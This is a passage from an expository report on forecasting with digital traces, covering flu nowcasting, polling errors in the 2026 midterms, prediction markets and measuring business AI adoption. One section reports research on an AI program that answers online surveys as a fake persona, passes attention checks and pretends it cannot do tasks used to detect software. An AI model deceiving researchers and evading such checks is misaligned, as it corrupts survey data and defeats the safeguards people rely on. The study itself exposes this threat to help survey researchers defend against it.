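If many people with flu stopped using Google, a model with fixed weights would wrongly estimate a large fall in flu. ARGO could adjust its weights if the shift were gradual, but refitting would not help if so few people with flu still used Google that their searches no longer showed when an outbreak had begun.

### How to test whether a gain lasts

The most useful test compares two models that use the same official data, seasonal pattern and refitting schedule, and differ only in whether they include trace data. If the models differ in other ways, the one with trace data might do better because of those differences, which could partly explain ARGO's advantage over the three-week model.

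As with elections, the forecaster should choose the search terms and the refitting rule in advance, then publish each estimate before the official figure appears. The forecaster should also save every download so that other researchers can check the model against the data available at the time. *Learning from pandemics* tests its models on 142 successive divisions of the data into training and test periods, which shows more about stability than a single division would.

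One good year is not enough to show that trace data improve flu forecasts. Suppose the model with traces is closer to the official figure than the model without them in 31 of 52 weeks. If the two models were equally good and the weeks were independent, the model with traces would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time. It would match or exceed the same success rate over three years, 93 weeks out of 156, only about 1 percent of the time. Flu errors tend to persist from week to week, so the forecaster needs more than three years of data, or much larger gains, to be that confident.

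Those years should include events that could break the relation, such as an outbreak outside winter, a burst of news coverage or a major change to the search engine. Researchers should also report the gain for each year separately. A model that reduces the baseline's error by 20 percent in its first year, 10 percent in its second and 0 percent in its third has an average gain of 10 percent, but a forecaster has little reason to use it in the fourth.

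## Whether polls are becoming less accurate

If polls are becoming less accurate, forecasts based on digital traces can outperform them more easily. Polling errors since 2000 show no clear upward trend, although polls have become harder to conduct. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, polls understated the Democrats' lead in the national House vote by about 5 points, but this error probably owed more to how pollsters adjusted their data than to whom they reached.

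### From telephone samples to online panels

Participation in American telephone polls fell to about 9 percent over two decades. Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* that telephone polling grew until 2012, then declined as people stopped answering, and that polls by web and text message took over.

Many online polls use a panel, a pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys repeatedly. Some panels take volunteers, while others invite randomly chosen people, usually by post. Pew Research Center (2026) sampled 9,302 members of its randomly recruited panel in January 2026, and 8,512 responded, a response rate of 92 percent. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3 percent.

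A low response rate does not bias a poll by itself, because by Meng's identity the error depends on how closely answering is related to opinion. But when response rates are low, a small difference in rates between groups causes a larger error. If Democrats and Republicans are tied and Democrats' response rate is 0.3 percentage points higher, the poll shows a Democratic lead of 0.4 points when the rates are 36.3 and 36 percent, and almost 5 points when they are 3.3 and 3 percent.

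Recruitment by post can reach people online polls miss. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 5,511 adults that first invited people to answer online and later mailed a paper form to those who had not. Nearly half the respondents used the paper form. But the fieldwork took more than four months, which is too slow for tracking a campaign.

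### Weighting on party and past vote

Pollsters now depend heavily on adjusting their samples after collecting responses. A common adjustment uses respondents' votes in the previous election. Morris (2026) argues in *All polls are models now* that polling has changed from a problem of design to a problem of modelling.

1. Ask people how they voted in 2024. Suppose 530 of 1,000 say they voted for Kamala Harris, the Democrat, and 470 for Donald Trump.
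2. Compare the answers with the official result. Trump won the two-party vote by about 1.5 points, or 50.75 percent to 49.25.
3. Count each Harris voter as 49.25/53, or 0.93 of a person, and each Trump voter as 50.75/47, or 1.08.
4. Recalculate the result. If 96 percent of Harris voters and 9 percent of Trump voters now support the Democrats, the party's lead falls from 10.2 points to 3.7.

Weighting on party identification works the same way, but there is no official count to use as the target. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) explains that its poll uses both the 2024 result and a three-year average of Pew's party identification figures. A three-year average is less noisy than a single survey, but it lags when many people change parties.

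Almost 70 percent of national polls in 2024 weighted on party or past vote, according to *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026). The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2025) tested such weighting on several dozen data sets that pollsters shared. The raw interviews overstated the Democratic margin in 2024 by an average of 8.6 points. Weighting on demographics reduced the error to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4.

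The adjustment can also make a poll's sample look too much like the last election's electorate. Many people who had not voted in 2020 voted in 2024. They leaned Republican, and polls underestimated how many there would be.

Because so many pollsters now make similar adjustments, their polls also agree more. In presidential battleground states, the spread between polls of the same race (the standard deviation of their margins) fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024. AAPOR found no sign that pollsters were copying one another and attributed the change to similar methods. Such agreement makes averages less useful, because averaging cancels errors that differ between polls but not errors they share.

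### Deciding who will vote

Pollsters also have to guess which respondents will vote. A likely-voter model estimates each person's chance of voting from their answers, their record in the state's voter file, or both. The pollster then drops people below a cut-off or weights each person by that chance.

Suppose 52 percent of registered voters support the Democrats and 48 percent the Republicans. If the model gives both groups a 60 percent chance of voting, the poll shows the Democrats ahead by 4 points. If 66 percent of Democratic supporters and 58 percent of Republican supporters actually vote, the Democrats win by more than 10. The poll is wrong by over 6 points even though every respondent told the truth about whom they supported.

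The choice of likely-voter model made a large difference in 2026. A YouGov poll from late September had Democrats ahead by 8 points among registered voters but by 15 among likely voters, defined mainly as people who said they would definitely vote. Cowan (2026), in *The Likely Voter Screen*, argued at the time that this definition was too narrow and exaggerated the Democratic lead, but the result was much closer to the likely-voter figure than to the registered-voter one.

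Relying on people's stated intentions isn't the better method in general, though. AAPOR found that 2024 polls that used voter files or models with several predictors were more accurate than those that relied on what people said about their own turnout.

### The midterms of November 2026

*The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 13 November 2026) is the most detailed early review. It compares polling averages from the last three weeks of the campaign with the House vote and with results in races where at least 95 percent of votes had been counted. The Democrats' margin was 3.5 points better than the averages, compared with a typical miss of about 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. This was the fourth-largest miss of the period, after 2020, 1998 and 2016.

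Polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote, but by mid-November the party was on course to win by about 14, so the polls missed each party's share by about 2.5 points. Some Senate polls did much worse, underestimating the Democratic margin by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. Democrats did better than the polls predicted in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polls were unbiased and their errors independent, a result this lopsided would occur about 0.2 percent of the time, so the errors almost certainly had a common cause.

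For comparison, AAPOR's figures for earlier presidential elections cover polls from the last two weeks of each campaign. A plus sign means that polls overstated the Democrat.

| Year | Average error, national polls | Average error, state polls | Signed error, national polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | 4.7 | −3.3 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | 3.3 | +1.4 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | 3.2 | −3.0 |
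| 2016 | 2.1 | 5.7 | +1.0 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 4.8 | +3.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 3.0 | +2.5 |

The average error of national polls was 2.9 points both in the four elections up to 2012 and in the three since. The average error of state polls rose from 3.7 points to 4.5, but their error in 2024 was the smallest since 1944. These figures are consistent with the much longer international record, in which average error has barely changed since the 1940s.

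The 2026 House polling error was larger than the national error in any of these elections, including 2020, whose national polling error AAPOR (2022) called the highest in 40 years. It was also unusually large for a recent midterm. Across all contests, polls overstated Republicans by only 0.6 points in 2022 and Democrats by 0.1 points in 2018.

Whether polls did worse in 2026 than in 2016 depends on which contests one counts. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, compared the polling error for the House vote with earlier average errors and judged 2026 worse. Morris averaged errors across offices and judged 2016 worse, because state polls did so badly that year.

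The polls were still right about who was ahead in most places. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), a Pew analysis of 27 Senate and governor races and the House vote, concluded that polls captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. But polling averages had Republicans ahead by 2.3 points in the Texas governor's race and 2.6 points in the South Carolina Senate race, and Democrats won both, according to *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026).

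### Turnout, recall or missing voters

Morris attributes most of the miss to likely-voter models. If Democrats had been less willing to answer polls, as Republicans seem to have been in 2016 and 2020, the samples should have contained too few Democrats. Morris tested for this shortage with the Strength In Numbers poll, which weights all adults to match the 2024 result.

Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favoured Harris by 5.2 points in 2024. According to The Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in 2026, the actual 2026 electorate had favoured her by about 5 points. In September and October, the "definite" voters preferred Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the projected margin of 14.

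Morris's poll also included voters who had changed sides. Among definite voters who had supported Trump in 2024, 9 percent now backed Democrats, compared with 7 percent in The Voter Poll. People who had not voted in 2024 favoured Democrats by 70 to 22 percent in Morris's poll and by 71 to 25 in The Voter Poll. Models based on voting history would have given many of these people a low chance of voting, and Morris found that the models relying most on history seemed to do worst.

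Other surveys had already shown the difference in enthusiasm. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found in early October that Democratic supporters were 17 points more likely than Republican supporters to be "extremely motivated" to vote. Among all registered voters, Democrats led by only 8 points.

Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting offer a rival explanation in *Total Recall Bias*. They argue that some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer said so, especially younger and less regular voters who were unhappy with his presidency. A sample with the right number of Trump voters would then seem to have too few. Weighting to correct this apparent shortage would count the more loyal voters, who still said they had voted for him, too heavily.

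Very few people need to misreport their past vote to bias a poll. An accurate sample of 1,000 people who voted in 2024 might include 493 Harris voters, of whom 473 now support Democrats, and 507 Trump voters, of whom 46 do. The true Democratic share is then 51.9 percent. If 10 of those 46 say they voted for Harris, weighting on past vote reduces the estimate to 51.0 percent, an error of almost 2 points on the margin. Nuttycombe and colleagues estimate that the real effect was 1 to 2 points.

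Morris's evidence can't rule this out, because both surveys rely on people's memory of 2024. If disillusioned Trump voters misreport their vote in both, the surveys will agree and both will be wrong. However, an error of 1 or 2 points would explain less than half of the miss in the House vote. Both explanations could be true, and turnout is the more likely explanation for most of the rest.

Nonresponse alone probably biased the polls in the other direction. Keeter notes that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take pre-election surveys, so unadjusted polls would have overstated Democratic support. Pollsters had good reason to correct for this but may have corrected too much. Nine days before the vote, the analyst Sean Trende raised that possibility, along with the risk of relying too heavily on 2024's turnout, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *What Might a Polling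 Miss Look Like?* (2026). Draeger (2025), in *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*, describes earlier races in which polls also underestimated Democrats, in New Jersey and Virginia in November 2025.

Some voters may also have decided late, as the political scientist Grant Davis Reeher suggested in Stanton (2026), *Trump questions midterm election results over "wrong" polls amid blue wave*.

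A few pollsters came close. AtlasIntel's final poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, and Rothschild reports that the company stood out for accuracy for the second election in a row. With dozens of pollsters, one will usually come close by luck, but the same one doing so twice is better evidence of skill. AtlasIntel's result also suggests that accurate polls were still possible in 2026.

### Online signals and prediction markets

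Polls missed the 2026 House margin by 5 points, so a forecast from trace data such as posts or searches that missed it by 3 would have clearly beaten the polling average. The reviews by Keeter and Stevenson scored only polls, so they provide no evidence that any online signal published before the election did better. Because the polls already had the Democrats ahead, a trace-data forecast could have improved on them only by estimating the size of that lead more accurately.

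Online popularity did not reliably win votes during the primaries. Moore (2026), in *Do internet super stars matter in elections?*, reported in June that campaigns increasingly sought viral moments and the support of internet stars, with mixed results in key races. This is weak evidence against using online followings to predict votes, since a streamer's endorsement may attract attention from people who can't vote in the race. Still, a forecaster couldn't simply pick the candidate with the most famous online supporters.

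Prediction markets, whose prices record what traders paid, are the strongest online alternative to polls. A contract that costs 75 cents and pays $1 if a candidate wins implies a 75 percent chance of winning.

Cutting and colleagues concluded that Polymarket, the largest prediction market, predicted the 2024 presidential election better than polls, particularly in swing states. But they compared the market's estimate of each candidate's chance of winning with the polls' estimates of vote share, which are different quantities. A poll showing a tie and a market giving Trump a 60 percent chance of winning can both be reasonable. Results in the seven swing states also tend to move together, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent elections would.

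The 2026 results were less favourable to prediction markets. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes an analysis by The New York Times, which found that markets performed no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the midterm campaign. The markets did better as election day approached and the polls became out of date.

Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, found that markets on the 2026 primaries were well calibrated, meaning that candidates given a 75 percent chance won about 75 percent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because giving both candidates a 50 percent chance in every two-person race would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help predict the winner. Yglesias concluded that markets added little to the polls.

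Traders read polls, so markets tend to repeat the polls' errors. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August, for example, the final polling average had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points and traders made her an overwhelming favourite, but she lost by about 1 point.

### Automated survey respondents

Artificial intelligence could damage online polls more than falling response rates have. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) describes a program that the political scientist Sean Westwood built to complete surveys by itself. The program answers as a persona with a given age, education and politics, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and writes in a style that suits the persona's education.

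In Westwood's tests, the program passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the standard attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Researchers also try to catch software with tasks that are easy for a machine but very hard for a person, and the program pretended it couldn't do them. Each completed survey cost about 5 cents, far less than a typical payment to a human respondent.

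A few fake answers can change the apparent leader in a close poll. In a poll of 1,500 people, a 2-point lead is 30 respondents, so adding 31 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it, at a cost of about $1.55. Westwood estimated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 election. Weighting offers little protection, because the program that writes the fake answers can give any age, party or past vote. If it gives the details of a group that rarely answers polls, the pollster will give its answers more weight.

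The study shows what such a program can do but doesn't estimate how many respondents in real polls are fake. Westwood wants panel companies to prove that their participants are real people. Random recruitment by post also helps, because an outsider would need a separate invitation for each fake entry, although a genuine panel member could still let software answer. Both defences make surveys slower or more expensive. Digital traces are no safer, since automated accounts can also post, follow and search.

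### What would show a lasting decline

Election results alone will take a long time to show whether polls are becoming less accurate. Suppose the typical polling error across a whole election has risen from 2.8 points to 4. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an analyst would need about 24 national elections to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. With one election every two years, that would take almost half a century.

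Researchers can learn more from each election by separating the sources of polling error. After the vote, they can use state voter files to check which respondents voted, then recalculate the poll with the correct electorate. Morris did something similar for one Wisconsin primary poll, using voter files to estimate who turns out in August. The error fell from about 24 points to 10, so more than half of it came from how the pollster counted the interviews.

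Pollsters can test for false memories using panels that recorded members' votes soon after the 2024 election. Any difference between those answers and what the same people say now is a direct measure of recall error, which pollsters can avoid by weighting on the original answers.

The 2028 presidential election will also help show whether polls are becoming less accurate. AAPOR could not tell whether polls underestimated Republican support in 2016, 2020 and 2024 because of a lasting problem or because Trump was on the ballot, and the 2026 polls overestimated it. The most worrying result would be an error that remained after researchers corrected for turnout and recall, and that grew with each election as fewer people responded. If the remaining error stays small, pollsters mainly need better turnout models, and polls will still be a strong rival to forecasts based on trace data.

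## Forecasting AI adoption

In 2025, estimates of AI use in American businesses differed widely across three kinds of evidence. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the share of firms using AI was about 7 percent early in the year and 10 percent in September. In surveys of workers, 35 to 40 percent said they used AI on the job. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, reported that about 45 percent of its customers were paying for AI by November.

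A forecaster who started from an adoption rate of 7 percent would expect AI to affect the economy much later than one who started from 45 percent. Researchers have since traced most of the disagreement between the surveys to differences in which activities they asked about and what they counted. The payment records are harder to reconcile with the official figure.

### The Census question

The BTOS divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business answers at most once every 12 weeks. Only about 10 percent respond, but that is still roughly 20,000 businesses a round. Until autumn 2025, the survey asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the Census Bureau chose this cautious wording to capture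 significant use and leave out incidental use.

The wording excluded many uses of AI, so a furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had argued for nearly a year that the official figure was too low. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) quotes the Bureau's own interviews in support of this view. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. Others said no at first, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

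In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", and the share reporting use rose from about 10 percent to 17. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown had stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, so some of the jump could be real growth. It can't be much, because use had grown by 3.9 points over the year to September, or about half a point every seven weeks.

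The differences in the effect between industries fit this explanation. By Allen's figures, measured use rose by about half in professional services, from roughly 23 to 33 percent, but more than doubled in manufacturing, from roughly 5 to 12 percent. The old question already covered a law firm that drafts contracts with AI, because the firm is producing a service, whereas a factory is more likely to use AI in its offices than on its production line.

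The change also ended the old series, and a Census economist told Kharazian that this was a reason to oppose it. Forecasters can't join the two series by adding 7 points to the earlier figures, because the right adjustment depends on the industry and probably on the year.

### The European projection

*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and their co-authors, uses the European Union's survey of firms as another way to estimate what the old question missed. The survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose, and what it uses them for. The paper reports that only 21 percent of European firms with AI used it in production, compared with 35 percent for marketing and sales and 31 percent for organizing business processes. On average, the share of firms using AI for anything was five times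 the share using it in production.

In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms reported using AI in production. Applying the European relationship between AI use in production and AI use for any purpose gives an estimate of 34 percent for any purpose, about the level of the Netherlands. The same calculation with October's figure of 10 percent gives 45.4 percent. A month later, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI use in any business function, and 17 percent reported using it.

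The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that the format of the questions explains part of this gap. A list of eight technologies reminds respondents of things they might not think of as AI, while the BTOS asks one general question with a few examples. Two longer BTOS supplements, which asked about more technologies or more business functions, found higher use. The European survey also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from the BTOS makes little difference. Allen adds that about a tenth of respondents say they don't know, and that firms used to the old question may still assume the Bureau is asking only about substantial use.

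The projection is probably too high as well. In Europe, about one in five firms that used AI used it in production. In the United States, the 10 percent of firms that said yes to the old question were almost three-fifths of the 17 percent that said yes to the new one. American firms probably don't use AI in production that much more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that production was among the functions for which American firms were least likely to use AI, far behind sales and marketing. Many respondents must have taken "producing goods or services" in the old question to cover most of what their business did, so multiplying their answers by a European ratio based on a narrower definition gives too large a result. The true figure for late 2025 was probably between 17 and 34 percent, but no survey has measured it closely enough to say where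 in that range.

### Counting firms and counting workers

Even a perfect survey question would give different figures for firms and workers, because most American firms are tiny and most employees work for larger ones. The table combines Allen's distribution of firms and jobs with rates of AI use in autumn 2026. Willison (2026) calculated those rates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* from six rounds of the BTOS.

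| Employees | Share of firms (%) | Share of jobs (%) | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0 | 26.6 | about 23 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 27.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40.7 |

Weighting the last column by the share of firms gives an adoption rate of about 23 percent, while weighting the same answers by the share of jobs gives about 34 percent. The Census researchers found a similar difference for the winter of 2025–26 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, whose abstract gives 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment.

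That removes much, but not all, of the gap with worker surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey, which academic economists run, found that 41 percent of the workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025. If 32 percent of employees were at firms that reported using AI, at least 9 percent of the workforce must have used it at other firms, even if everyone at the firms that reported it was a user. This calculation is rough because the two surveys don't cover exactly the same people, but it suggests that the BTOS still misses some use, either because managers don't know about it or because they don't think it worth reporting.

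Worker surveys disagree. In Pew Research Center's 2025 figures, 21 percent of workers used AI at work, about half the share in the Real-Time Population Survey. Estimates also depend on the frequency of use measured. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers had used generative AI at work at all, 35 percent had used it in the past week, and 12 percent had used it every day.

The highest figure comes from a survey of executives, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which estimated in November 2025 that 78 percent of employees worked at firms that had adopted AI. The survey weights firms by employment and counts a wide range of technologies as AI, from language models to robots and self-driving vehicles. For language models alone, the figure was 54 percent. Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to say that they use AI. *Firm Data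 on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A forecaster who read 78 percent as a measure of how much work AI was doing would greatly overestimate it.

### What Ramp's payments show

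The Ramp AI Index counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index covers more than 85,000 businesses and reached 55.9 percent in September 2026. Businesses don't have to recall their AI use or interpret a question, so the index avoids the wording problems that affected the BTOS.

Ramp's index, like most digital trace data, covers a self-selected group. Firms that adopt new expense software may also be quicker to buy AI. Goldschlag argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that such data can't show national adoption without proper reweighting. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless says that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, although the index describes only Ramp's customers.

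The payment data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software, and Ramp thinks it undercounts businesses that use Google's Gemini through their existing office subscriptions. Unused subscriptions, however, count as adoption as long as someone keeps paying.

The change in the Census question tests how much of the gap came from wording. In November 2025 Ramp's figure was 45 percent. The old BTOS question had given 10 percent and the new one gave 17, so the rewording closed about 7 points of the 35-point gap. Kharazian was right about the Bureau's undercount and the reason for it. Still, as the Bureau's defenders argued, a sample of businesses across the economy is a better basis for a national figure than one company's customers. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects who Ramp's customers are, although the BTOS's own undercount must account for some of it.

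Ramp's data were more useful for timing. Its index jumped from 26 percent in January 2025 to about 39 percent a few months later, then rose more slowly. Adoption as measured by the BTOS also accelerated at the start of 2025 and slowed in the second quarter. Two sources with such different flaws are unlikely to show the same pattern by chance, but a single episode doesn't establish that they usually move together.

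### What AI companies' usage records show

AI companies can see how people use their products in more detail than surveys or payments show. For its first Economic Index, published in 2025, Anthropic sorted conversations with its chatbot Claude by the work task they resembled and matched those tasks to occupations. According to Goldschlag's summary, software development and writing made up about half of all use, and AI was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of occupations.

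The last figure means that a quarter of an occupation's tasks turned up in conversations with Claude, whether or not people in that occupation were asking. A question about a contract might come from a lawyer, a tenant or a law student, so a survey of lawyers would be better evidence of how many lawyers use AI.

In OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT accounts, writing was the most common task at work. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to more than 70 percent in June 2025. (Goldschlag's summary mistakenly gives these as figures for work-related messages.) A forecaster who used the growth in total messages to estimate adoption at work would therefore have overestimated it.

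Each provider also has data only on its own customers. Among Ramp's customers in December 2025, 36.8 percent paid OpenAI, 16.7 percent paid Anthropic and 4.3 percent paid Google. Those shares add up to 57.8 percent, but only 46.6 percent of these businesses paid for any AI, so many must have paid more than one provider. Adding up the providers' customer counts would have overstated adoption by at least 11 points.

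One provider's records can be a worse guide to business adoption than data covering several providers. According to the St. Louis Fed's account of the Ramp data, OpenAI's share has been level since late 2025, while Anthropic's grew rapidly and overtook it. Anyone with only OpenAI's records would have concluded that business adoption had stopped growing, but the overall index rose by 9 points in the first nine months of 2026.

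The number of accounts can also differ from the number of users. Suppose 300 employees of a company have a ChatGPT account and 200 have a Microsoft Copilot account, including 150 who have both. The company has 500 accounts but only 350 users. If several people share a login, the number of accounts can instead understate the number of users.

A count of users also depends on what makes someone "active". Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, explains that Microsoft's dashboard counts anyone who has deliberately used Copilot at least once in 28 days, so someone who tried it once counts the same as someone who relies on it all day. Young cites the workplace-monitoring company ActivTrak, which found that 57 percent of AI users spent less than 1 percent of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. About 82 percent of users continued from one quarter to the next, but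 only about 2 percent made AI a consistent part of their work. ActivTrak monitors only its clients' employees, so these figures have the same selection problem as Ramp's.

Software agents could further weaken the link between activity and people, because they can carry out long tasks without someone typing each request. If agents were running around the clock, businesses' use of AI would be spread more evenly over the week than their other activity. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for this in Ramp's records of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers measure use. Token use followed the same weekly pattern as spending on company cards, falling sharply at weekends, and weekend use showed no sign of rising over time.

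That is good evidence that most business use still depends on people being at work, but it doesn't show that token counts track the number of those people. An engineer who used to ask a chatbot ten questions on a Tuesday may now start ten agents on a Tuesday instead, each using far more tokens than a question did. Token counts can therefore grow quickly while the number of users stays the same.

### Testing firms' own forecasts

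The BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in the next six months. Because the Bureau repeats the survey, researchers can test these expectations out of sample by comparing the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and more recently close to their expectations. BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of less than 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries. TechInformed gives two examples from the paper. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in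 six months, but it grew by 14 percent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

An error of 2 points has to be compared with how much adoption changes. Under the old question, use rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, or about 1.6 points every six months. A forecast of no change over six months would therefore have missed the national figure by about 1.6 points on average. The BEA average may include industries where use changed more, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 2-point error alone doesn't show that the forecasts were skillful.

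Firms' forecasts have looked better since adoption sped up. The new question allows three comparisons between expected and actual adoption. The expectations come from an earlier essay by Goldschlag, from Bonney and colleagues, and from Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The actual figures come from the biweekly results listed in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The "same pace" column extends the average growth since mid-November 2025.

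| Forecast made in | Firms expected (%) | No change (%) | Same pace (%) | Actual, about six months later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 21.3 | 17.3 | – | 20.6 |
| April 2026 | about 22 | 19.8 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| May 2026 | 22.7 | 19.5 | 21.9 | 25.0 |

Firms' forecasts missed by an average of 1.9 points, while assuming no change missed by 4.5. But in the two cases where a trend was available, extending it did about as well as asking firms. The last two rows also cover almost the same months, so together they provide little more evidence than a single test.

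Some evidence suggests that firms can foresee a change in the pace of AI adoption, which no trend line can do. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old rate. Growth in actual use sped up about six months later, at the beginning of 2025. This is only one case, and he identified the turning point afterwards, but it is the strongest reason to prefer the expectations firms report in the survey to extrapolating the past trend.

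Forecasts for single industries deserve less trust. TechInformed reports that professional services and finance underestimated their own growth up to the second quarter of 2026. But Goldschlag puts the standard errors of the industry figures at about 1 to 3 points, so a 3-point miss in one industry may be mostly noise. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* also found no statistically significant change in finance between December 2025 and May 2026.

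The same caution applies to short-term movements in the survey. In September 2025, a widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo showed AI use falling from around 14 percent to 12 percent among companies with at least 250 employees, and some readers took this to mean that the boom was fading. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use at those companies under the new question had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. Even the national figure fell by 1.4 points in two weeks early in 2026 before it recovered. Averaging six rounds reduces this noise and includes every panel once.

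In October 2026 the Bureau reworded the question again. Following an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence, and gives new examples such as SI-powered forecasting. The last result under the old wording was 24.6 percent, and the next two were 24.2 and 25.0, so the change had no obvious effect. A small effect is still possible, because an unfamiliar term might lower the figure while more concrete examples raise it.

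Lichtenberg reports that 28.2 percent of firms expect to be using AI within six months. The article calls this "another" 28.2 percent, but the figure includes firms that already use AI. Extending the past year's growth gives 29 percent for May 2027. If firms underestimate by as much as they did last time, the result will be about 30.5 percent. A forecast of 28 to 31 percent is a reasonable start, as long as the question stays the same.

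### Forecasts from payments and usage

No comparable test supports forecasts based on payment or usage records. Ramp's index estimates adoption in the current month, and Goldschlag's review of findings from private data includes no forecasts that researchers checked against later adoption.

A rough check is possible with the published figures. In late December 2025 the BTOS stood at 17.7 percent and Ramp's index at 46.6. By September 2026 the index had risen to 55.9. If the BTOS had grown in proportion, it would have reached

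17.7 × 55.9 / 46.6 = 21.2 percent

and if it had risen by the same number of points, it would have reached

17.7 + (55.9 − 46.6) = 27.0 percent

The actual figure in September was 23.8 percent, so one method's estimate was 2.6 points too low and the other's was 3.2 points too high. A forecaster could not have known from the data which method to use. Both estimates were also nowcasts, since they used Ramp's figure for September itself, yet they were no more accurate than the expectations firms had given about half a year earlier. A model with many months of both series, with Ramp's customers weighted by size and industry, might do much better.

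Payment data are stronger evidence than surveys when the outcome is spending. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65 percent in October 2026 to a new peak. A survey that asks only whether firms use AI could not show this increase, because a firm that already uses AI would give the same answer even after doubling its spending. An investor forecasting an AI company's revenue would learn more from the payment data than from the BTOS, although customers of the company who don't use Ramp may behave differently from those who do.

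### Matching the source to the question

Allen recommends choosing a survey according to what one wants to know, and the same approach works for payments and usage records.

| What to forecast | Most suitable source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | BTOS | Changes in wording, and about 10 percent of firms respond |
| Share of workers using AI at work | Real-Time Population Survey | Small samples, and workers report their own use |
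| Share of workers whose employer has AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty | Broad definition of AI, so best treated as an upper limit |
| Business spending on AI | Payment records such as Ramp's | Customers are not a sample of all firms |
| How much people use AI, and for what | Providers' usage records | Each provider sees only its own accounts |

The choice of measure can also affect forecasts of the wider economy. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found that output had grown faster in the industries and states where more workers reported using AI, but they did not find the same pattern with the BTOS measure. This may be partly because their BTOS measure varied only between industries, while the worker measure also varied between states and so gave them more to compare. They call the results descriptive, and faster growth may lead to more AI use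 instead of the reverse.

### A combined index

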